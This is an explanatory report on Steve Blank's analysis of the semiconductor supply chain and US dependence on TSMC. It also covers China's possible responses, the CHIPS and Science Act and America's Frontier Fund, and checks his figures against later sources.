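# Steve Blank on the semiconductor industry and US chip policy

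## How Blank explains the chip industry

Steve Blank is an American entrepreneur and Stanford University teacher who writes about the semiconductor industry and US chip policy. Semiconductor companies make chips, the pieces of silicon that process and store information in phones, cars, power grids and weapons. Blank argues that very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and that US reliance on one of them, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), puts US security at risk. He bases this argument on his account of how the industry works, which he gives most fully in *The Semiconductor Ecosystem*, a blog post of 25 January 2022.

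Blank knows the industry mainly from the business side. He came to Silicon Valley in 1978, after repairing fighter planes in Thailand during the Vietnam War, and worked at eight technology companies in 21 years. *About Steve* lists two semiconductor companies among them, Zilog and MIPS Computers, and Applied Materials' *Steve Blank* page says both made microprocessors. After retiring in 1999, he developed the ideas behind the Lean Startup, a method in which founders treat their business plan as guesses to test on customers. Since 2016 he has also taught national security classes at Stanford, beginning with Hacking for Defense, where students work on problems supplied by military and intelligence agencies. In 2021 he and two former Pentagon officials, Joe Felter and Raj Shah, founded a centre to expand such teaching and advise on policy (Blank, 2021, *The Gordian Knot Center for National Security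 Innovation at Stanford*). He joined a technical advisory board in 2020 at Applied Materials, which sells machines to chip factories and so stands to gain when governments pay for new factories.

Blank's 2022 post probably grew out of his teaching. In class notes from November 2021, he lists his own "Chip Industry Tutorial", dated that September, as required reading and describes drawing a map of the industry for the students. The post came out seven months before the CHIPS and Science Act became law, so the "CHIPS Act" in its opening sentence is an earlier measure. Congress had put chip provisions into the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021 without funding them. According to a summary by ITIF (2021), a Washington technology think tank, a White House review of June 2021 urged Congress to fund those provisions. Communications Daily's *'Take the Lead' on Chip Shortage* (2021) reports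 that the Senate was about to pass a wider competition bill on the day the review came out.

There is little evidence of the post's influence. It has 25 responses on Blank's site, mostly thanks from readers, with a few duplicates and some promotion from a company that sells chip designs. A podcast directory lists a 15-minute audio version from April 2022. West Point's Modern War Institute published Blank's notes on the 2021 class before they appeared on his own site, but those notes are separate from the post. Silicon Valley Defense Group's *SVDG Talks* featured Blank and Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, explaining how the industry fits together. An attendee's notes, *EE 292P* (2026), record Blank still lecturing on the industry's structure at Stanford in January 2026. People in defence and teaching circles evidently ask Blank to explain chips, but it is unknown whether any official or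 company has used the post itself.

### From design to packaged chip

Blank describes the industry as a chain. Companies at the bottom supply those above them until a fab, the factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, has every design, machine and material it needs. The processor inside an iPhone passes through most of this chain.

Apple starts its chip designs with IP cores licensed from Arm, a British company. IP cores are ready-made circuit designs that customers license and build into their own chips. Blank counts more than 150 companies that sell them. In *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) estimate that IP cores add only 0.9% of the value in the whole chain. US companies held 52% of the market and European companies 43%.

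Apple's engineers then add their own circuits using electronic design automation (EDA) software. They decide what the chip should do, draw a schematic of its components, turn the schematic into a physical layout, and check that the layout will work. Engineers drew all this by hand until the 1970s, but a modern chip has billions of components. Blank estimates that a large team takes two to three years to design a complex processor, which at that point still exists only as data. Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor dominate the EDA market. Blank calls all three American, though he notes that the German company Siemens now owns Mentor.

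A fab needs materials to make a physical chip from the data. Blank lists silicon wafers, more than 100 gases, polishing slurries, light-sensitive liquids called photoresists, and photomasks, the transparent plates that carry the circuit pattern. He names no leading supplier for any of them, and this is the least detailed part of his account. According to Khan and colleagues, Japanese companies supplied 56% of wafers and US companies supplied none. Siegel writes in *Chokepoints, Tollbooths, and the Complexity of the Sovereign Semiconductor Industry* that Japan also makes nearly all advanced photoresists, and names Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and JSR as the main producers. A country that has its own fabs and design companies could still be unable to make chips if it can't get these materials.

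The fab also needs wafer fab equipment, the machines that work on the wafer. Five companies dominate this market: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. Khan and colleagues explain what the machines do. A deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer, and the fab coats the film with photoresist. A lithography machine shines light through the photomask, and the light dissolves parts of the photoresist in the shape of the circuit. An etching tool carves that shape into the film underneath. Other machines strip off the remaining photoresist, clean the wafer and flatten it for the next layer. A chip may need dozens of layers, and inspection tools check for errors throughout. Blank says the whole process takes more than 1,000 steps and that a fab has about 500 or more machines.

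Apple is a fabless company, meaning that it designs chips and pays another company to make them. Google and Amazon likewise design chips for their own use, while Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom sell theirs to others. A fabless company uses design software and licensed design blocks to produce a finished design, which it sends to the manufacturer.

That design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. The foundry buys machines and materials, develops its own process for using them together, and makes working circuits on blank wafers. For logic chips, which do the computing, TSMC is the top foundry and Samsung is second.

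Intel traditionally worked as an integrated device manufacturer, a company that designs chips and makes them in its own fabs. Blank sorts these companies by product: memory (Micron, SK Hynix), logic (Intel), and analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and electrical power (Texas Instruments, Analog Devices). They use the same software, materials and machines, and produce chips under their own names.

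The companies in the last stage package and test the chips. They cut the wafer into separate chips, mount each one in a protective case with metal connections, check that it works and ship it to the customer. Blank again names no leader. According to Siegel, ASE Technology of Taiwan has more than 30% of this market in 2025. Packaging is labour-intensive and the easiest stage to enter. Khan and colleagues attribute 9.6% of the value added to this stage, compared with 29.8% to design and 38.4% to fabrication.

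Blank announces seven types of company but lists eight, without explaining the mismatch. He does say that foundries and integrated manufacturers differ only in whose chips their fabs make, and counting those two together would give seven. The order of his list is a bigger problem than the count, because it suggests that an integrated manufacturer sits between the fabless company and the foundry, when it does the work of both. Khan and colleagues avoid this problem by treating design, fabrication and packaging as stages, and the fabless, foundry and integrated models as ways of dividing those stages among companies. This helps with Samsung, which Blank lists as a foundry and Kleinhans and Baisakova (2020), in *The global semiconductor value chain*, a primer for policymakers, describe as an integrated manufacturer. Samsung is both. Blank also describes Nvidia and Qualcomm as systems companies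 that once bought chips off the shelf. That history fits Apple and Amazon, but Nvidia has always been a chip designer.

### The printing-plant comparison

Blank compares a fab to a plant that prints books. An engineer designs a chip with design software, as an author writes a book with a word processor, and then picks a fab that suits the type of chip. The fab buys silicon, chemicals and machines, as a printing plant buys paper, ink and presses, and turns out millions of identical copies. The comparison works well for the division of labour, because a newcomer can see from it how Nvidia can be a chip company without owning a factory and why a foundry can serve companies that compete with each other.

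The printing analogy makes changing suppliers look easier than it is. An author can send the same manuscript to almost any printer, but a chip designer has to choose a fab's manufacturing process first and design for it. As IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains, the fab supplies a process design kit, a package of information for designing and checking chips on one process. A company that loses its foundry therefore cannot just send its files to another one. It has to adapt the design, which may have taken years, to a different process and check it again.

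The comparison also makes the factory sound like the routine part of the business, but Khan and colleagues estimate that fabrication adds more value than any other stage, including design. Blank guards against this impression by adding that chips are probably the most complicated products ever manufactured.

### Why so few companies remain

Blank writes that 17 companies made the most advanced chips in 2001. In January 2022 he counted two, Samsung and TSMC, and he attributes the decline to cost. One advanced lithography machine from ASML cost $150 million, and a fab for 3nm chips cost $20 billion. (The nanometre figure labels a manufacturing generation, and a smaller number means a newer one.) The building adds to the cost because it has to deliver gases, liquids and power to every machine at the right moment and temperature.

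Lithography machines account for only part of Blank's $20 billion total. *The Fab visualizations*, an unsigned online book, suggests that a leading-edge fab usually has at least ten machines of the most advanced kind, which print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. At Blank's price, ten of them would cost $1.5 billion, less than a tenth of the total.

Costs on this scale favour companies with very large sales. Blank puts the average cost of getting a new 3nm chip ready for manufacture at $500 million, which is $5 a chip for a company that sells 100 million and $500 a chip for one that sells a million. Scale helps fabs too. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, points out that a foundry can spread its research spending across many customers, and that its machines stand idle less often because those customers are busy at different times. This is why Blank thinks that owning both the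 design work and the fabs, once Intel's great strength, has become a disadvantage.

GlobalFoundries' exit from leading-edge chip development fits Blank's account closely. The company, a large contract manufacturer, had planned to begin early production of 7nm chips in 2018 but stopped developing the process that August. Communications of the ACM reports that this left TSMC as the only dedicated foundry still developing leading-edge processes.

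Blank's explanation predicts that concentration will be greatest where companies have to keep paying for the next generation of chips. He does not compare DRAM with analog chips, but that comparison also supports him. Makers of DRAM, the short-term memory in computers, have to keep up with each new generation or lose money. Kleinhans and Baisakova report that the eight largest sellers held 97% of the DRAM market in 2005, and that by 2019 just three held 95%. Analog chips gain little from smaller circuits, so their makers feel much less pressure to buy the newest machines. The ten largest analog suppliers had only 62% of their market in 2019.

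Cost explains Intel's decline less well, because Intel could afford to build fabs and fell behind anyway. American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis* describes a company that once led the world but by April 2024 ranked last of the three companies still mass-producing advanced logic chips, with no 3nm production of its own. A company needed money to stay at the front, but it also had to make each new process work.

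Whether Blank should have counted Intel in 2022 depends on where the leading edge begins. Generation labels are mostly marketing, and Wong and Plummer (2023) warn against comparing them between companies. They report that Intel's 10nm process roughly matched the 7nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, and that Intel's 7nm matched their 5nm. Intel was making 10nm chips when Blank wrote. There were two companies at the leading edge, as he says, if it meant 5nm, and three if it included the previous generation. The encyclopedia article *Semiconductor industry* gives three for 2021. Counts for 2001 also differ. Blank gives 17 companies, while a news feature, *Intel slipped—and its future now depends on making everyone else's chips*, gives more than 20. The number falls sharply in every count. Leaving Intel out still matters for a reader in Washington, because the count then includes no American company,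 even though Intel was one generation behind.

### The figures since 2022

In the same post, Blank also puts the price of "one chip factory" at more than $10 billion and the price of a fab that makes 3nm chips at $20 billion. He doesn't explain the difference, but both figures are reasonable if the first describes advanced fabs in general and the second only the newest. Intel puts the price of a new fab at $10 billion to $15 billion in an introduction to its business, and TSMC's first 3nm fab cost $19.5 billion according to *Semiconductor industry*.

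Most of his numbers have since gone up.

| | Blank, January 2022 | Later figure | Where the later figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | $600 billion expected in 2022, whole industry | $215.9 billion in 2025, Nvidia alone | Siegel |
| New leading-edge fab | $20 billion (3nm) | $20–30 billion (3–5nm), perhaps $50 billion (2nm) | *EE 292P* |
| One EUV machine | $150 million | About $180 million, or $380 million for the newest type | *The Fab visualizations* |
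| Manufacturing steps | More than 1,000 | More than 2,500 | *EE 292P* |
| Companies at the leading edge | Two | Three | *EE 292P* |

The fab prices and step count in the table come from Blank's guest lecture in January 2026, so they show how his account has changed but don't independently confirm it. The sales row compares Nvidia with the whole semiconductor industry, but it gives a sense of the growth. Nvidia's revenue in 2025 was more than half of the industry's 2019 sales, which Kleinhans and Baisakova put at $412 billion.

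The rise in fab prices strengthens his explanation. A single 2nm fab would cost $50 billion, more than twice what he quoted for 3nm four years earlier. Yet the number of companies at the leading edge has not fallen further. The 2026 class notes list TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the companies able to innovate there, and Intel put a new process, 18A, into production in 2025. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, wants to be the fourth and plans to mass-produce 2nm chips in 2027.

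By Siegel's figures, TSMC took in $121.9 billion in 2025, nearly ten times the $12.6 billion that Samsung's foundry business took in. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review puts TSMC's share of advanced chips at 90% in 2024, while the notes from Blank's lecture put it at about two-thirds, probably because the two define "advanced" differently.

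## Dependence on TSMC and how China could exploit it

Blank warned against relying on TSMC in an essay published in June 2020, a year and a half before his map of the industry. It appeared on his site as *The Coming Chip Wars* and, in a slightly different version, as *The Chip Wars of the 21st Century* in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence and foreign policy. He argues that China could cut American companies off from TSMC's chips without invading Taiwan, and that the United States could not replace them quickly. By his figures, about 60% of the chips TSMC made at the time were for American companies.

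### The comparison with oil

Both versions open by claiming that controlling advanced chip manufacturing may prove to be like controlling the oil supply in the 20th century. Blank writes that the country in control can "throttle the military and economic power of others". Governments were using chips this way long before TSMC became dominant. Kumar (2026) writes in *The Endless Chip War* that the United States kept chip technology from the Soviet Union during the Cold War, which held back Soviet precision-guided weapons, and used trade pressure in the mid-1980s to weaken Japan's chip industry.

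A lost chip supplier is harder to replace than a lost oil supplier. Refiners can usually switch from one country's oil to another's with some adjustment, and governments keep large reserves. A company that loses TSMC has to rework its designs before another manufacturer can make them, and any chips it has stockpiled lose value as newer ones come out.

A country that seized an oil field would still have the oil if the foreign engineers left, but one that seized a fab would have only machines, which need a constant supply of materials, spare parts and skilled staff, much of it from abroad. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, quoted Blank's oil comparison in 2022 and argued against the fears based on it. The think tank cited an industry study that found at least 50 bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, most of them in the United States or allied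 countries.

### The Huawei rule

Blank wrote the essay in response to a May 2020 US Commerce Department rule that required foreign chipmakers using American technology and equipment to get a licence before selling to Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. A House committee had reported in 2012 that Huawei could not or would not explain its relationship with the Chinese government. In 2019 the Commerce Department had restricted sales of American technology to the company, though it waived the restrictions in some cases.

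The new rule was aimed at TSMC. Huawei designed its own chips but depended on TSMC to make the advanced ones. Blank expected that without those chips, Huawei would fall behind Apple and Samsung in phones and Cisco in network equipment. TSMC announced a $12 billion fab in Arizona the same month, which Blank took as a sign that it had chosen the American side, at least for now.

The rule supports Blank's claim that a country can use chip supply to throttle a rival. However, the United States' power came from the American machines and technology in TSMC's fabs, none of which it owned. Control of advanced chipmaking is therefore divided between the place that has the fabs and the countries that equip them, and China could threaten the fabs without gaining control over the equipment makers.

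### What Blank thought China might do

On his own site, Blank guesses at China's goals and ranks them in the order he thinks its leaders would prefer:

1. Restore Huawei's access to TSMC.
2. Stop the restrictions from escalating.
3. Get sole access to TSMC, which would shut American companies out.
4. Make sure that nobody can use TSMC's fabs.

He cites no Chinese official or document for this order. The War on the Rocks version describes much the same goals without ranking them.

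In the mildest course Blank describes, China would negotiate, perhaps accepting limits on sales of Huawei's network equipment, which brought in 34% of Huawei's revenue, in return for chips for the rest of the business. If talks failed, he thought China might begin a large disinformation campaign. China would accuse the United States of waging illegal economic war, claim that it could forbid TSMC to sell to American companies because it considers Taiwan a Chinese province, and tell the Taiwanese that Washington would never fight over a chip company. Blank was unsure how well this would work, since Chinese campaigns had failed to get Beijing's preferred candidate elected in Taiwan that January.

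China could also apply trade pressure, as it had against South Korea over an American missile-defence system and against Australia over its call for an inquiry into the origins of the coronavirus. More extremely, it could sabotage the fabs. Blank also imagined China nationalising TSMC's two older fabs on the mainland and then firing a missile at one of the older fabs in Taiwan. It could threaten to destroy another every week until TSMC agreed to sell only to China.

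Blank considered an invasion extremely unlikely because it carried the highest risk of an American military response. He thought China had learned to expect little more than protests from Washington when it took Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012 and when it imposed new restrictions on Hong Kong. But missile strikes on Taiwan would also be acts of war, and Blank doesn't explain why the United States might fight over an invasion yet tolerate weeks of bombardment. The trade pressure is more plausible because China had already used it on other countries.

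### How quickly the United States could recover

If the United States lost TSMC, its companies would have to turn to Intel, Samsung or GlobalFoundries. Blank estimates that recovery would take at least three to five years (at least three in the War on the Rocks version) and cost tens of billions of dollars. In both versions, he warns that the US defence and consumer electronics industries would be set back by at least five years.

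Blank's estimate of the time is reasonable, but his estimate of the cost looks too low. An industry study quoted by Defense Priorities estimated that replacing all of Taiwan's foundries would cost $350 billion and take three years or more. That would restore supply for the whole world, so the American share would be smaller, but probably still more than Blank allowed for. TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that three years is optimistic. Although the company already had the process and the engineers, its first fab there took about four and a half years to go from announcement in May 2020 to commercial production, which Focus Taiwan reported began in the fourth quarter of 2024.

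Blank also used TSMC's plans to show how little one Arizona fab would help. TSMC intended to make 250,000 wafers a year there, compared with 13 million in Taiwan. He says this is 3%, but it is 1.9%, and the notes from his 2021 class give 2%. The correct figure slightly strengthens his case. But counting wafers understates the fab's value, because Taiwan's 13 million include wafers from older fabs, and TSMC planned to make some of its most advanced chips in Arizona.

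### Would destroying the fabs help China?

Blank claims that China would come out ahead even if it destroyed every TSMC fab in Taiwan, because China would then have advanced foundries and the United States would not. This is the weakest part of the essay, and his own evidence counts against it. He reports that China used 61% of the world's chips and imported about $310 billion worth in 2018, and he calls Chinese-made chips low quality. He also names Samsung as an alternative for American customers. Without TSMC, the leading foundry would have belonged to Samsung, which is based in South Korea, a US ally.

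China itself relied heavily on TSMC. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) estimates that Chinese companies could make only about 6% of the chips that China's consumer electronics industry needed, and that TSMC supplied 70% of the rest. The 70% figure is probably too high, since electronics makers also need many memory chips, which are not TSMC's business. Even if the true share were much lower, China would lose a major supplier by destroying the fabs.

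China would also need foreign machines to build up its own fabs afterwards, and Blank leaves out how the countries that make them would react. One reader objected in a comment on his post that China would face America's allies as well as America. In *Target Taiwan*, a paper for Defense Priorities, Goldstein (2025) expects US allies to draw closer to Washington if China attacks. If he is right, the Netherlands and Japan would probably join the United States in cutting off China's access to the machines.

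Defense Priorities argues that even if China captured the fabs intact, it would lack the imported supplies to run them and would struggle to keep TSMC's engineers. It quotes a US congressional commission's warning that an uncontrolled shutdown would damage machines that take months or years to repair or replace. Some people in China have called for a takeover anyway. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) cites Chen Wenling, a well-known Chinese economist who in June 2022 urged China to seize TSMC. McKinney accepts that such examples don't settle the matter, but they show that influential people in China count TSMC among the possible gains.

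Blank's claim is somewhat stronger in 2026 than it was in 2020, because China is preparing to do without TSMC. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Sherry Hsiao reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using overseas foundries for their advanced chips. Buying less from TSMC would reduce China's losses if the fabs were gone. Meanwhile, the American AI industry depends on Taiwan more than ever. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that China could erase the US lead in AI by taking the island.

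Even so, attacking the fabs would benefit China only relative to the United States, and it could start a war. Defense Priorities cites a RAND estimate that a year of severe war would shrink China's economy by 25–35% and the American economy by 5–10%. The attack would be a net gain only if Beijing cared far more about its position in chips than about its economy as a whole.

### Taiwan's chips as a deterrent

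Many people in Taiwan believe that the world's need for their chips protects them, an idea known as the silicon shield. On this view, China would hesitate to attack a supplier it needs, and the United States would have a reason to defend Taiwan. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the related possibility that ASML's lithography machines could do more to prevent a war over Taiwan than aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons.

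Defense Priorities doubts the shield would hold. If China fears losing Taiwan's chips, it can wait until it makes enough of its own. If it is willing to risk war with the United States to gain Taiwan, a chip shortage is unlikely to stop it. Hsiao adds that Beijing wanted unification long before the AI race and would want it even without any economic benefit. The lack of an attack so far is weak evidence for the shield, since fear of the US military could explain it just as well.

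Goldstein (2026), who directs the Asia programme at Defense Priorities, welcomes TSMC's new fabs in Arizona but warns that they could give the United States a sizable economic interest in protecting Taiwan. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, published that November, he writes that the investment may come to seem like "a large bribe" to secure American protection. He argues that guarding TSMC's fabs in Taiwan cannot justify US military intervention against China.

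Blank asked in 2020 whether the United States would go to war over chips but did not answer the question. He saw danger in China's belief that Washington would not fight, while Goldstein thinks Washington would be right to stay out. Goldstein's argument is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the Arizona fabs, which are meant to make the United States less dependent on Taiwan and, he accepts, should do so in theory. If they succeed, Americans will have less reason to fight for the fabs in Taiwan, so Goldstein's warning applies mainly to the years before Arizona can replace much of Taiwan's output.

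### How the forecasts turned out

Blank expected Washington to block sales of chipmaking equipment to China next, and in 2022 it restricted sales of advanced equipment. He also wrote that TSMC's Arizona fab would not produce chips until 2024, and it began production late that year. He deserves less credit for the second forecast because he was repeating the company's schedule and doubted that the fab would be built.

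Blank was less accurate about when China would act. He said it might move before the 2020 presidential election, and suggested that its economic troubles might make it unwilling to wait until afterwards. China did not attack or seize TSMC's fabs before or after the election. He also thought a new administration might reverse the restrictions on Huawei, but the Biden administration tightened chip controls.

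Blank's main warning was that if Washington banned equipment sales or stopped TSMC from serving more Chinese companies, China would turn from negotiating with the United States to forcing TSMC to do its bidding. Washington did restrict equipment sales, but by late 2026 China had not carried out the embargo or the strikes he described. The regulators' proposal to keep Chinese companies out of foreign foundries suggests that China is instead trying to build an industry that doesn't need TSMC. Blank described China's plans for self-sufficiency at length but did not list them among its possible responses.

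### TSMC and Arizona in 2026

TSMC still makes most of the world's advanced chips. Defense Priorities put its share of advanced logic chips at 92% in 2022, and Asia Times put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at about 90% in autumn 2025. Taiwan's share used to be almost the same as TSMC's, but the two will diverge as TSMC makes more advanced chips in Arizona.

TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4nm chips and is now profitable. The second is already built. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call, reports that TSMC is installing machines there and expects to mass-produce 3nm chips from the third quarter of 2027. According to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, TSMC is due to move equipment into a third fab in September 2027 and has begun preparing the site for a fourth.

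Taiwan remains well ahead of Arizona. TSMC began mass-producing 2nm chips in Taiwan at the end of 2025, while SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment* reports that the third Arizona fab should make them before the end of the decade. The same report describes plans for a cluster of Arizona fabs that would make more than 100,000 wafers a month, a scale TSMC calls a gigafab. That is at least 1.2 million a year, nearly five times the output Blank quoted in 2020, but only about 9% of the thirteen million he gave for Taiwan.

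In July 2026, TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, for a total of $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), says this will pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants. TSMC set no firm dates, and its chairman, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the schedule would depend on the market. He also said that TSMC was building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years.

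The Commerce Department attributed the new investment to a trade deal that the United States and Taiwan signed on 15 January 2026, while Wei attributed it to demand from American customers. Under the deal, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in US chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan will guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit (Thompson Hine, *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade Investment*, 2026). In return, the United States capped its tariffs on Taiwanese goods at 15% (MLex, *US, Taiwan sign semiconductor trade deal*, 2026). Companies can also temporarily import chips free of tariffs while they build plants in the United States (TTNews, *Taiwan Trade Pact Pledges $500 Billion for US Chipmaking*). In September, Taiwan's economy minister said that companies planned to invest a further $20 billion, but gave no details (AsiaOne, *Taiwan says its companies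 plan to invest another $25b in US*, 2026).

In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called on Taiwan to move half its chipmaking capacity to the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, rejected the idea within days, Asia Times reported. President Trump still expects the United States to have half the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that the Arizona fabs will make a meaningful difference soon enough, because shortages of labour and water limit how fast TSMC can build.

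## Subsidies, long-term investment and export controls

In his 2021 class on semiconductors, Blank asked how policymakers decide which problem they want to solve. His notes list three: China's access to American technology, its use of that technology in weapons, and the loss of TSMC if China blockades or invades Taiwan. He left the choice to the students. It matters because each problem needs a different policy tool.

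The first problem calls for export controls and tighter screening of foreign investment in American companies, both of which Blank lists as possible answers. The second calls for narrower rules based on who is buying a chip and why. These rules are hard to enforce because the same processor can work in a data centre or a weapon. Neither kind of rule would help if TSMC's fabs stopped working. To guard against that, the United States would need more fabs outside Taiwan, and companies are unlikely to build enough without subsidies because making chips costs less in Taiwan.

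The tools can also work against each other. Blank warned in 2020 that a ban on equipment sales might push China to move against TSMC, so a policy aimed at the first problem could make the third one worse. The US government has used subsidies and controls together anyway. The CHIPS and Science Act became law in August 2022, and the Commerce Department restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China that October. Bown and Wang (2024) surveyed chip policy around the world and found that governments still rely on subsidies and tariffs but increasingly add export controls, investment screening and merger reviews.

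### Blank's case for industrial policy

A month after the Act became law, Blank argued in *National Industrial Policy* that it was only a start. For decades, he writes, both American parties had assumed that markets allocate money best when government stays out of the way. Companies moved factories abroad to cut costs. Investors put money into social media, online shopping and games, which paid off quickly and needed no factories. Private investors therefore set US industrial policy by default. Blank thinks that this was good enough while the United States had no technological rival, but that the US government failed to notice when China became one.

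Taiwan's government put up almost half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, which supports Blank's view. His evidence that Americans turned away from hardware is weaker. A professor told a team in his 2021 class that Stanford students taking software courses outnumbered those taking hardware courses by ten to one, and the class discussed whether this was true or just an anecdote. Blank also overstates how far Washington stayed out of the market, since it put trade pressure on Japan's chipmakers in the 1980s. Intel's decline had more to do with its manufacturing process than with too little investment.

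Blank says China, by contrast, used its last three five-year plans to invest in semiconductors, supercomputers, AI, biotechnology and other fields, and tied its commercial technology companies closely to its military. He thinks the United States lacks a comparable strategy for new technologies and suggests imagining "the CHIPS Act times ten", but he gives no budget or list of programmes.

### The $700 billion comparison

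Blank's main figure for China is more than $700 billion in guidance funds, in which central and local government agencies invest alongside private investors and state-owned companies. The CHIPS and Science Act provides about $52 billion for semiconductors, so on these figures China's funds are more than 13 times as large.

The two amounts are not really comparable. The guidance funds cover many technologies, while the $52 billion is for chips alone and excludes the Act's tax credit for companies that build fabs. Blank also doesn't say whether the $700 billion is a target, money raised or money spent. The difference could be large, because a fund can announce a target long before it raises the money. The $700 billion is evidence of China's large ambitions, but it can't be used to work out how much more China has spent on chips.

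Blank concedes that Chinese investment has "at times" been "redundant and wasteful", but argues that it still produced a series of surprises, including hypersonic weapons and rapid advances in space and semiconductors. He doesn't trace any of them to the guidance funds, and China might have developed the weapons through ordinary military spending. *EE 292P*, the notes from the January 2026 class, records that by 2022 many executives of the "Big Fund", China's national chip investment programme, had been arrested for fraud.

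Waste and corruption don't mean the programme failed. A private investor who loses money on nine chip companies out of ten might have to close, but a government that wants a secure supply may consider the tenth company worth the cost. According to the same notes, China is one or two generations behind and will probably succeed eventually. Blank may not have made that prediction, because the class had several teachers and only the account of the industry's structure and the comparison of chips with oil are credited to him by name.

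### Why Blank wanted a private fund

Blank wanted more public money for technology, but he didn't trust government agencies to invest it. He names several existing programmes, among them the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm funded by the CIA, and says that such programmes have largely failed to turn new technologies into large businesses. He gives four reasons:

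1. Government agencies have little access to top investors who could help them make technical investment decisions.
2. They lack the skills to help founders turn technical ideas into commercial companies.
3. The Defense Department encourages start-ups but doesn't buy enough from them to help them grow.
4. No public or private fund provides patient capital, meaning investment in technologies that may take more than a decade to mature.

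The fourth reason is the most relevant to chips. Venture capitalists want businesses that can make a profit within ten years, so a new industrial process that takes longer may run out of money before it becomes profitable. But Blank gives no results for any of the programmes he criticises, so it is hard to tell which of the four problems did the most harm.

His solution was America's Frontier Fund, which planned to raise $1 billion from public and private sources. He called it the most promising effort he had seen. He argued that, as a non-profit, it could invest for the country's long-term benefit instead of maximising profit. He disclosed that he had known two of its leaders, Gilman Louie and Steve Weinstein, for decades, but did not mention his advisory role at Applied Materials.

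Louie was an odd choice, because he founded In-Q-Tel, one of the programmes Blank had just criticised. Blank also warns that the country can't depend on billionaires who happen to be interested in defence, and names Peter Thiel as one. But Thiel backed the fund, as did Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. *Working the Refs*, an investigation by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project, warned that the fund could let Schmidt steer taxpayers' money towards his own investments. Louie later told Fortune (2024) that the non-profit's donors had "no financial interest" in its investment business. That answers the charge of direct profit, but a donor could still influence which technologies the government supports.

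The fund was also less of a non-profit than Blank suggested. CyberScoop's *White House backed fund promises to accelerate 'deep tech' advancements in cybersecurity* describes a for-profit investment fund housed inside a non-profit organisation. In November 2022 America's Frontier Fund announced a commitment of up to $100 million from New Mexico's State Investment Council. A council official told the Albuquerque Journal, in *State Investment Council earmarks $50M for new Roadrunner Venture Studios fund*, that the state wanted both financial returns and new jobs.

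### What became of the fund

New Mexico reorganised its commitment in August 2024. Half went to Roadrunner Venture Studios, an Albuquerque company that the fund had helped to start and that turns laboratory and university research into businesses. The other half went into a new fund for later investments in those businesses. One of the first, Hydrosonics, makes equipment for producing hydrogen and had raised about $875,000. This work may be useful, but it does little to reduce American dependence on TSMC. Even the full $1 billion would have paid for a twentieth of the 3nm fab that Blank priced at $20 billion.

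The US government soon began to supply some of the patient capital that Blank said was missing. In December 2022, three months after his essay, the Pentagon and the Small Business Administration (SBA) announced a loan programme for private funds that invest in critical technologies. OODA Loop, a technology news site, describes it as a source of "patient capital" for fields such as semiconductors and advanced materials. According to the SBA (2024), applications opened in autumn 2023 and the first licence was granted in July 2024.

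Mathews (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is committing $150M to a maritime-tech VC fund* that America's Frontier Fund had joined the programme by early 2025, and that another member, Mare Liberum, can borrow up to $150 million if it raises $120 million privately. Interest accrues, but the fund repays nothing for ten years. Private managers choose the investments, which avoids Blank's first two objections to government investing. The loans don't address the third, because a start-up still needs the Pentagon to buy its product. Ten years is also about as long as venture capitalists already wait, and Blank wanted longer-term capital.

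Joining is also slow. Mare Liberum's vetting took about ten months and cost more than $100,000 in legal fees. The Pentagon had selected 23 of the more than 386 firms that applied.

### What the CHIPS and Science Act has built

The Act's subsidies cover part of the cost of a fab, to offset the higher cost of building in the United States rather than Taiwan. Steinfeld (2025) finds that the money has already contributed to new fabs across the country. It is harder to say how many of those fabs would have been built without it. TSMC and Intel both announced projects before the Act passed, TSMC in Arizona two years earlier and Intel in Ohio in January 2022, but both companies expected federal help.

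Estimates of the jobs created by the CHIPS Act vary widely. *CHIPS Act Funding Hits $1.5B Intel Ohio Milestone* (Mills, 2026) cites a working paper that attributes 42,465 to 54,385 jobs to the Act, including indirect ones. The Commerce Department projects more than 115,000 manufacturing and construction jobs from 23 projects. The Commerce figure is a forecast, while the working paper estimates jobs already created, so they could both be right. Neither measures how many advanced chips the United States could make without Taiwan, which is what matters for Blank's argument.

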